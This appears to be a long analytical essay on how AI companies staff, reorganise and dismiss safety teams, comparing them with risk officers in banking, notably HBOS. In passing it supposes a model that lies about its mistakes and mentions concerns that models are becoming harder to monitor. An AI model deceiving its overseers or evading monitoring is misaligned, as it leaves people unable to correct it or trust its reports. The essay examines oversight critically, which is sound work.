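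Google then put the team and several related groups under Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president, who said in 2021 that the combined organisation would double to 200 researchers. Adding researchers would not by itself have made the team more independent, since Google's managers would still have had to approve papers like the disputed one before publication.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. According to the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, it had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of its staff to other teams, leaving about seven people. A vice-president told staff that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers, and that the team was evolving, with more of the effort moving into product teams. About five months later, during company-wide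 layoffs, Microsoft closed what was left of the team.

After the closure, Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. It later reported that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, and that more than half of them worked on it full time. But the Ethics and Society staff had specialised in turning written rules into product changes, and the totals do not show whether anyone else took over that work.

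In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the department building its generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. They may have been able to fix faults sooner there, but they now reported to managers whose success depended on the products they were supposed to question.

CNN reported in January 2026 that three people had recently left the already small safety staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk has said that safety at xAI is everyone's job, the sort of arrangement the three lines model is meant to prevent.

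### Cuts to Meta's privacy and risk reviewers

Ordinary risk functions lose staff too. In October 2025, Meta laid off employees who reviewed its products for privacy and other risks. The New York Times reported that more than 100 people lost their jobs. Meta said it was replacing many manual reviews with automated ones and that these would be more consistent. NPR had reported in May that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

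Speed was part of the attraction, as it was at the AI companies. A product team that used to wait for a reviewer could fill in a questionnaire and get an immediate decision. This may work well for a small change to a menu, but it is riskier for a new kind of feature, because the questionnaire's designers may not have thought of the questions that matter.

Meta could dismiss its reviewers, but it still had to assess the privacy risks of new products before launching them. This was required by a 2019 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which also included a $5 billion penalty. An outside assessor checks the programme. If the automated reviews are poor, the regulator can ask for the records and punish the company, though perhaps only after the product has harmed people.

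The law therefore protected the reviewers' task but not their jobs. Superalignment had neither protection, because no law required OpenAI to research how to control future AI systems. OpenAI could drop the work, change its aims or give it fewer chips, and nobody outside the company had the right to inspect what remained. Even under California's SB 53, OpenAI could close a team like Mission Alignment, as long as its published framework did not depend on that team.

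Meta decided that it could manage with fewer privacy reviewers, even though their work was familiar, had a legal basis and was backed by a recent multibillion-dollar penalty. This suggests that companies may neglect AI safety for reasons other than its being new or speculative. Better arguments about existential risk may not be enough to save a safety team if a frontier company's leaders want savings or faster launches.

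### How many people work on safety

Headcounts might show whether these reorganisations reduced safety work or only moved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and that about 16 were left by August of that year. He described those who left as giving up individually rather than leaving together. Meanwhile, according to Obsolete, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024. If these figures are right, the share of staff working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to about 1%.

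Kokotajlo's figures are one person's estimate. He had left OpenAI in April after losing confidence in its leadership, but he had worked with many of the people he counted. His category is also narrow, so his 30 might exclude an engineer who trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, even if OpenAI counted that engineer as safety staff.

In March 2026, Olson made what she called a rough estimate covering more companies. Secondary accounts of her column give a total of about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, including roughly 200 at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. Olson and Kokotajlo were probably counting different kinds of work, so although OpenAI's safety staff may well have grown, her 200 and his 16 can't show by how much.

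The share of a company's staff working on safety depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, including 100 who do only safety research and 300 engineers who spend a quarter of their time on safeguards. Counting only the full-time researchers gives 2% of staff. Adding the engineers' hours gives the equivalent of 175 people, or 3.5%, and counting everyone who does any safety work gives 8%. If the company breaks up its research team and tells every engineer to think about safety, the first figure falls to zero and the last one rises.

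A safety team can also grow more slowly than the rest of the company. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed job advertisements at the leading AI companies and found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic within a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Advertisements show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it employs. But if many of the new staff sell the models, more people in the company will have a reason to object to a delay.

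### Integration or demotion

OpenAI's leaders say that being close to research gives safety staff more influence. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger in July would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He also told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Gizmodo mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders but conceded that it had no direct evidence of a worse motive for the change.

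Some people outside the company agree with the principle. After OpenAI closed Superalignment in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could set the two groups against each other. The Next Web says a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". Ali and colleagues' interviews also support early involvement.

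Suppose a tester finds that a partly trained model lies about its mistakes. In a separate safety department, the tester writes a report, the head of safety asks the head of research for help, and researchers may not get to it for weeks. If one vice-president runs both groups, that person can assign ten researchers to the problem the same afternoon. But the vice-president may also decide that the lying is too rare to matter and that the researchers should finish the next model instead. To object, the head of safety would then have to appeal to someone above their own manager.

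Glaese is responsible for the progress of research as well as its safety. The Basel Committee tells banks to avoid this kind of conflict by keeping the head of compliance out of business lines. Glaese's background in alignment may make her more sympathetic to safety staff than another research manager would be, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and her successor may have a different background.

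A company could keep most of the advantages of integration by putting some safety staff inside research teams and leaving a smaller group outside to check the results. Banks do something similar when they have risk staff in the mortgage department as well as a separate risk department. Both groups are needed because the people inside learn about problems first, while the people outside can report them with less fear of their managers.

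To tell integration from demotion, an outsider would need to compare what safety staff could do before and after the change. If they used to receive a model ten days before its launch and now work on it from the start of training, they have gained earlier access, which an organisation chart would not show. If they still receive it ten days before but now report to the person responsible for launching it, they have lost independence and gained nothing. Their computing budget should also grow at least as fast as the work they have to check.

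How a company treats unwelcome findings would be even better evidence. Useful details would include how often safety staff recommended a delay before and after the merger, how often the company agreed, and whether anyone could take a disagreement to someone above the vice-president. Fewer recommendations could mean that early fixes had made delays unnecessary or that staff had stopped asking for them.

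The evidence since July 2026 mildly favours OpenAI, because the August pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra both came after OpenAI put safety under Glaese. But outsiders don't know whether safety staff could have forced either decision. The outside assessors who started work there in November could collect much of the missing information if OpenAI lets them study how it makes decisions as well as how its models behave.

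## Why safety staff resign or are dismissed, and what follows

When a company weakens its safety team, the team's members can leave or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and applied them to anyone who is unhappy with an organisation. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work.

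Managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who might otherwise leave. But if leaving is very easy, people may leave without complaining. Hirschman also expected the people who care most about quality to leave early, so that an organisation in decline loses its most useful critics.

Hirschman saw that some harms reach people even after they leave, unlike the poor service that a railway passenger escapes by taking the bus. A lawyer who leaves a company before it commits fraud escapes most of the consequences, but a researcher who thinks a company's model might kill everyone is in just as much danger after resigning. The researcher may stay for fear that the company would become more reckless without them. Hirschman warned that this reasoning can keep people in their jobs far too long, because staying seems more important the worse things get. One of his examples was the American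 officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but hardly ever resigned in protest.

### The cost of leaving and of speaking

Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually. Suppose a researcher receives $2.4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the researcher leaves after one year, they keep $600,000 and give up $1.8 million of future pay. Many lawyers and bankers face the same kind of loss.

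Legal agreements can make it expensive for staff to speak about a company after leaving. Nearly every technology company uses confidentiality agreements to protect secrets such as training methods. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the critic uses only public information.

Rival employers make leaving easier. California, where most of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. In 2024, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman left OpenAI for a competitor, Anthropic, where both could continue similar research. But rivals have their own secrets to protect, so they may hesitate to hire someone who lost their last job over an alleged leak.

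Public attention also makes it easier to speak out. An AI researcher who resigns over the risk of human extinction can reach millions of people in a day, while a procurement officer who resigned over a supplier's weak passwords would struggle to interest a newspaper. The attention may tempt some people to exaggerate, and it makes modest complaints, such as one about the quality of a biology test, easy to miss.

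### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's silence agreements

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 over existential risk rather than any single product. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and he refused, although he expected to lose vested shares as a result. He told The New York Times that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox. Former employees who signed could never criticise OpenAI or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned, whereas employees who leave a company early normally give up only future pay. OpenAI could also bar them from the occasional sales in which staff could turn shares into cash.

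Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. One of its co-founders acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

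Kokotajlo's refusal is the clearest case of a departing employee changing a company's rules. The change required both his willingness to lose $1.7 million and a journalist with leaked documents. It affected what former staff could say, but not how OpenAI tested its models.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism from staff, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws mainly cover illegal conduct, and many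 of the dangers they worried about involved none.

Companies would find the request about going public the hardest to accept. If a researcher tells the board that a model is too dangerous to release, and the directors hear the evidence and disagree, the researcher may conclude that the internal channel has failed even though the directors think it worked.

That summer, Press Herald (2024) carried a report that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. The SEC forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to it. In July, five senators wrote to Altman after employees warned of rushed safety tests, according to Whistleblowers Blog. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz published, they pointed out that OpenAI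 required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether it followed such rules itself.

The publicity also corrected the record on the unapproved GPT-4 test in India. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan noted that Microsoft had denied the test took place but reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. They cited the episode as evidence that OpenAI put profits before safety.

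### The departures of February 2026

News reports sometimes group very different disputes together. In February 2026, the American radio station KFGO reported "alarm bells" from three OpenAI employees in one week. A researcher had resigned over advertising, the company had dismissed a safety executive, and an engineer had written about feeling an "existential threat" from AI, apparently meaning lost jobs rather than human extinction.

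Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she warned that advertising could be used to manipulate users, who had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs. A company's privacy lawyer might have raised the same objection. OpenAI carried on with the advertisements.

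The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after she had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The order of events is consistent with her having been dismissed for opposing the plan but doesn't confirm it, since a person who opposes a product can also break a rule.

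Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, left in the same week for reasons that are harder to classify. In a public letter to colleagues, he warned that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, within himself and at the company. But he named no launch or decision he opposed, and he wanted to write and perhaps study poetry. Later that month, Anthropic gave up its broad promise to pause, but nothing in Sharma's letter connects his departure with the change.

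Other safety staff have left for different reasons. Miles Brundage wanted more freedom to publish, and David Robinson objected to the way OpenAI learned from its failures. Counting them all as people who resigned because AI might kill everyone would overstate the evidence of alarm inside the companies.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over existential risk in September 2026, though he was not on a safety team. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, so his job was to help build the company's models. His main fear was AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

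Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a high valuation of the company (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). He still had a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up shares he had not yet earned.

Coxon revealed no misconduct, though Axios called him a whistleblower. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that it would have to cut corners later and that models were becoming harder to monitor just as the pressure to win increased. He also thought fear of OpenAI and China sometimes went too far and helped people justify pushing ahead.

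Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and some current Anthropic employees supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A company lawyer who publicly estimated that the employer's main product had a 10% chance of killing its customers would probably soon lose the job. Coxon's exit seems to have given people inside Anthropic an occasion to speak up, and they gave up less than he did.

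In response, dozens of members of Congress called for action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Their proposals included a special committee on AI and a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems. But the House of Representatives had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no urgency. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it.

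New York's city council was considering its own AI bills. Its speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to testify and had asked Coxon to appear at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of the big AI companies, The Straits Times reported that day in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Four days after Coxon's post, Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach and *Pacing the Frontier* had both come before the post, and Coxon resigned partly because of the breach, so the post's separate effect on OpenAI is impossible to measure. The post probably made people who had ignored the earlier news aware of the danger.

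### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). In its first statement, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

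Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the testing nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

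Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored. He said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this and called the stated reason a pretext. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, in a joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

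Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI had dismissed her for a quite different reason, accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. An IT security team would treat improper reading of an executive's email as a serious breach whoever did it. The department's records should show whether she made that request, and so could support part of her account.

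OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between safety staff inside and outside the company.

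Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated the breach with METR (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Someone leaking secrets might use disappearing messages, but so do many people who merely value their privacy, and the messages that could show which was true here no longer exist.

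In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had removed anything sensitive from a document on preparing for advanced AI before showing it to three outside researchers. He had also annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his concerns.

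Disputes over what safety researchers may share with outsiders are likely to recur, because the researchers need outsiders to check their work and many of those outsiders are old colleagues or friends. Company lawyers also consult outsiders, but usually law firms, whose duty of confidentiality is well understood. A written list of what Korbak could show METR would have protected both him and OpenAI.

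The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI made METR one of its embedded assessors in November. It had promised such access before the dismissals, so it may have always planned to do this, or the publicity may have made the promise harder to break.

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. In 11 sets of questions, they asked, among other things, what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast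 so that the models could ship on time. If so, those employees raised the relevant weakness through the proper channel, and their complaint had no effect.

### What lawyers and auditors have to disclose

Lawyers have firmer rules about when to complain and to whom. An American rule requires a listed company's lawyers to report serious violations internally. It also lets them tell the SEC without the company's consent in some cases, such as to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury. A lawyer who believes the company dismissed them for reporting under the rule may tell the board.

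In 2002 the SEC proposed requiring outside lawyers to withdraw and notify the SEC if they got no proper response to a report of serious wrongdoing, a step known as "noisy withdrawal". Lawyers' associations objected that clients would stop confiding in their lawyers, and the SEC never adopted the proposal. Frontier AI companies could similarly object that managers might start keeping bad news from safety researchers if a law forced the researchers to report every serious disagreement.

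Bar rules in most American states also allow lawyers to reveal a client's secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. A similar rule for AI researchers would not cover a 10% chance of disaster, even though that risk would justify calling off a launch.

A listed American company must tell investors within four business days if its outside auditor, the accounting firm that checks its accounts, resigns or is dismissed. It must describe any serious disagreement with the auditor about its accounts or the scope of the audit during roughly the previous two years. It must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with this description, and publish the letter.

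Under a similar rule for safety staff, OpenAI would have had to state within days whether Korbak, Balesni and Wang had disagreed with it about monitoring or outside access, and publish their replies, though it could have withheld technical secrets. Instead, employees exchanged rumours for the week between the first report of the dismissals and the researchers' letter.

As a listed company, Anthropic would have to disclose a serious dispute over its accounts if its auditor resigned, but no comparable rule would apply if the leader of its alignment research resigned over a dispute about extinction. Even under the auditors' rule, few companies report a disagreement when their auditor leaves, and an auditor who wants to avoid trouble can blame a dispute over fees. Because the rule covers one accounting firm per company, a safety version would more sensibly apply to the head of a safety team than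 to every researcher.

Compliance officers and IT security staff have no such public disclosure rule either. Even a bank that follows the Basel Committee's guidance explains the departure of its head of compliance only to its banking supervisor. In this respect, AI safety teams are more like other risk staff than auditors are.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting dangers, or use contracts to silence them. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more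 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The protection also covers only reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

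These conditions exclude most of the people in the cases above. Hitzig was worried about advertising, which is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Coxon built models rather than assessing their dangers, and he expressed his general fear publicly. Korbak and Balesni probably had jobs that the law covers, but METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so the law would not have protected their disclosures to either one. They might have had a strong case if they had taken the same information to the attorney general.

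Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected employees who report that a company is breaking the AI Act. The protection extends to employees who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. But the report must still concern a breach of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an American bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would also protect employees who tell regulators or Congress about a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken.

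Most of these rules draw the line at illegal conduct, which suits lawyers and compliance officers because that is what they look for. Legislators could move the line, as Grassley proposes, but courts would then have to decide whether a researcher's fear was reasonable when experts disagree about the danger. They have much more experience judging whether an accountant had good reason to suspect fraud.

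### What the companies lose, and who is missing from the record

When a safety employee resigns, the company loses that person's knowledge and the objections they would have raised. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so Anthropic may have lost little expertise. When Leike left OpenAI, the company closed his team. OpenAI also lost Korbak soon after METR raised questions about the Hugging Face breach.

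A safety team can lose critics without shrinking, which makes the loss harder to see. Suppose ten members of a fifty-person team would object strongly to a risky launch, and six of them resign over one. The company hires six replacements who have read about the resignations and want the job anyway. The team still has fifty people, but perhaps only four will object strongly to the next risky launch. The resignations might also make managers more careful, because they want to avoid more bad publicity. These cases don't show which effect is larger.

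Dismissals can also affect people who keep their jobs. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote that their treatment had made colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI's memo may have reassured some of those colleagues, but outsiders cannot count the concerns that employees decided not to raise.

Most departures are never explained publicly. Only a few of the OpenAI safety staff whose departures Kokotajlo counted for Fortune became public critics. Some of the others may have wanted a better job or a rest, and some may have been afraid to speak out because of agreements they had signed. The well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to why safety staff usually leave.

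The people who stay are also missing from press accounts. A tester who threatens to resign and then stays has no reason to tell a newspaper about it, whether or not the threat won two more weeks for a test.

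## How risk and safety officers have fared in banking and hazardous industries

Most of what outsiders know about disputes inside AI companies comes from former employees and journalists. Banks and aircraft makers have had similar disputes for much longer. When a bank collapses or an aircraft crashes, official investigators can often obtain internal emails and meeting minutes and question people on both sides of the dispute.

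### Paul Moore and HBOS

Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accountancy firm KPMG, was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks. Halifax, a mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland had merged to form HBOS in 2001. Moore's department checked whether the rest of the bank followed the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. The FSA required a bank to fill this role and had to approve whoever held it, so Moore formally had more protection than any safety researcher at an AI company.

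Moore gave his account in a February 2009 memo to a parliamentary committee, which *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reproduces in full. In 2004, his department reviewed whether the sales culture at Halifax had got out of control, and concluded that it had. Moore says he told the board to slow down and to consider how much sales growth it could achieve without putting customers and staff at risk. The minutes left this out. He complained to his boss, the finance director Mike Ellis, who replied that he thought the minutes were fine.

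Later, someone left the full version of a critical report by Moore's department out of the audit committee's papers. Moore circulated it himself, and Ellis objected that this made it look as if they were "making an issue of it when we're not". Moore says Ellis also reprimanded him for suggesting that someone in his job should report directly to a non-executive director, one of the board members who oversee the managers.

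HBOS told Moore in November 2004 that he would have to leave. The chief executive, James Crosby, wrote that the decision was "mine and mine alone". Moore sued under the whistleblowing law, and in mid-2005 HBOS paid him substantial damages in a settlement that required him to keep quiet.

According to Fraser's *HBOS whistleblower hits back at James Crosby's claims*, Crosby gave a parliamentary commission a quite different account of the same events in 2012. He said that Ellis was about to retire and that HBOS wanted to raise the profile of its risk staff by creating a group risk director with a seat on the executive board. He gave the job to Jo Dawson, whose experience was in the business rather than in risk, because he thought her standing with colleagues would give the department influence. He said this left no suitable role for Moore, and denied removing him for raising challenges.

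Moore answered that HBOS could not have made him redundant, because the FSA required his role. But the FSA only required the bank to have somebody in the role, and HBOS proposed Dawson. As with the privacy reviewers at Meta, the law protected Moore's task but not his job.

Moore also told the FSA that Dawson was unfit for the post. After consulting the FSA, HBOS's audit committee asked KPMG, the bank's auditor and Moore's former firm, to investigate. The Financial Services Authority (2009) later reported that KPMG had held about 80 hours of interviews and meetings with 28 people. KPMG did not think the evidence showed that Dawson was unfit, and it found no evidence that HBOS had dismissed Moore for being too robust in his job. According to The Independent's *Exit Crosby, the banker who ran out of credit*, KPMG attributed his dismissal to personal differences. Moore says KPMG failed to interview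 key witnesses.

Personal differences are hard to separate from a risk officer's work. Suppose an officer tells six executives that their departments are breaking the rules, and four of them no longer want to work with the officer. An investigator who interviews those four will hear about the officer's tone and manner. The investigator can honestly report a clash of personalities, even though there would have been no clash without the warnings.

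HBOS failed in October 2008, and taxpayers and a rival bank, Lloyds, rescued it. Crosby had joined the FSA's board while he was running HBOS. He resigned from the board in February 2009, the day after Moore's allegations came up in Parliament. In *Sir James Crosby’s resignation statement and CV*, he repeated that the investigation had found no merit in the allegations.

In April 2013, the parliamentary commission called HBOS's risk function "a cardinal area of weakness" and said this was "a matter of design, not accident" (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*, 2013). It held Crosby responsible for the design and his successor, Andy Hornby, responsible for failing to fix it, but it blamed the chairman, Lord Stevenson, above all.

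The verdict supports Moore's complaint that risk staff were too weak to restrain the executives. It doesn't settle why he lost his job or show that he foresaw the collapse. The warnings he documents in his memo mostly concern selling at Halifax, while the losses that would have bankrupted HBOS came from corporate lending, foreign lending and the bank's own investments. Corporate loans alone lost about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011. Moore seems to have identified a culture that resisted criticism before anyone knew which loans would go bad.

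### How three lines of checks missed the bad loans

HBOS had adopted the three lines model, and outside consultants approved the design in 2004 but warned that it would work only if the central risk department had "teeth". *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA, explains in detail why the model did not work.

Risk staff inside each HBOS division earned more when the division did well. The central department, Group Risk, was supposed to correct for this, but Dawson told the parliamentary commission that it had influence but no authority or right of veto. Three people held the post of group risk director in three years, and none had a background in risk. HBOS had given the job a higher rank, as Crosby said, but by the end of 2005 its three most senior risk specialists, including Moore, had left.

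The failures were clearest in lending. The heads of the corporate and international divisions in practice approved large loans in each other's divisions. Group Risk checked a sample of loans afterwards, but only to test whether staff had followed the approval process. Internal auditors did not judge the quality of lending decisions either, because they thought Group Risk or the divisions had the expertise.

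Suppose a developer borrows £200 million to build offices with no tenants lined up. The right people sign the forms, Group Risk confirms that they signed, and the auditors see no reason to look further. They have all followed procedure, but nobody outside the lending business has asked whether the developer can repay. Anthropic's annual outside review could miss a bad decision because it too checks only procedures.

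The regulator, the FSA, made a similar mistake. In early 2004, it was so worried about risk management at HBOS that it raised the bank's minimum capital ratio from 9% to 9.5%. In December, the month Moore left, it lowered the ratio back to 9% and said it was confident in the quality of the bank's risk staff. The FCA and PRA were surprised that the FSA kept relying on the 2004 assessment after so many of those staff had left. But they found no evidence that Crosby had improperly influenced the bank's supervision from his seat on the FSA's board.

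Official inquiries are also slow to hold anyone responsible. The FSA took action against only one HBOS executive, the head of corporate lending. In 2022, the PRA and FCA closed a six-year investigation of other former senior managers, covering more than two million documents, without taking action. Since 2016, British banks have had to say which senior manager is responsible for what, which should make it easier to hold individuals to account.

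### Whether banks with strong risk officers do better

HBOS is only one bank, and people study it because it failed. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. These were all the publicly listed ones among the 100 largest, and together they held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

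Ellul and Yerramilli used the companies' public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each risk function was in each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of its six measures concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than average. The researchers combined the six using principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights to capture the most variation between banks, so they did not have to decide which measure mattered most.

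The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This averaged 4.7% across the sample. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, its tail risk the next year was between 5% and 13% lower, depending on the statistical method. At an average bank, that would reduce the typical loss on a bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

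The differences were larger in the financial crisis. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and their return on assets was higher by an amount equal to 89% of the average. Ellul and Yerramilli advise great caution about the size of these effects, partly because the crisis figures do not account for hidden differences between banks.

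One such difference is caution. A cautious bank may make safer loans and also hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer would be a sign of the bank's caution and not the cause of its safety. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade than other banks and did not strengthen them any faster, so they apparently learned little from the crisis.

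The researchers tried to separate the effect of a bank's risk function from the effect of its culture in two ways. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any attitude to risk that never changes. They also predicted the strength of each bank's risk function from the changes that other banks of similar size had made to theirs after 1998, since a bank that strengthened its risk function because its peers did may not have become more cautious in other ways. Stronger risk functions were linked to lower tail risk in both tests. But banks of similar size also have other things in common, so I consider this decent evidence that strong risk officers help, not proof.

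The index also measures rank, pay and meetings, not whether anyone stopped a bad loan. HBOS would have scored better on some components after replacing Moore with a director on its executive board, but badly on board oversight, since its group-wide risk committee met only once, in January 2005. The weak oversight may have mattered more. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index, banks with better board oversight before the crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during it, while higher relative pay for the risk officer was mainly associated with higher profits. A frontier AI company that appoints a well-paid head of safety therefore meets only some of the index's criteria.

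### The bank rules on challenging a model

Banks also have rules for checking mathematical models, such as those that predict how many borrowers will default. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance on this, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the incentives, competence and influence to find a model's faults and get them fixed.

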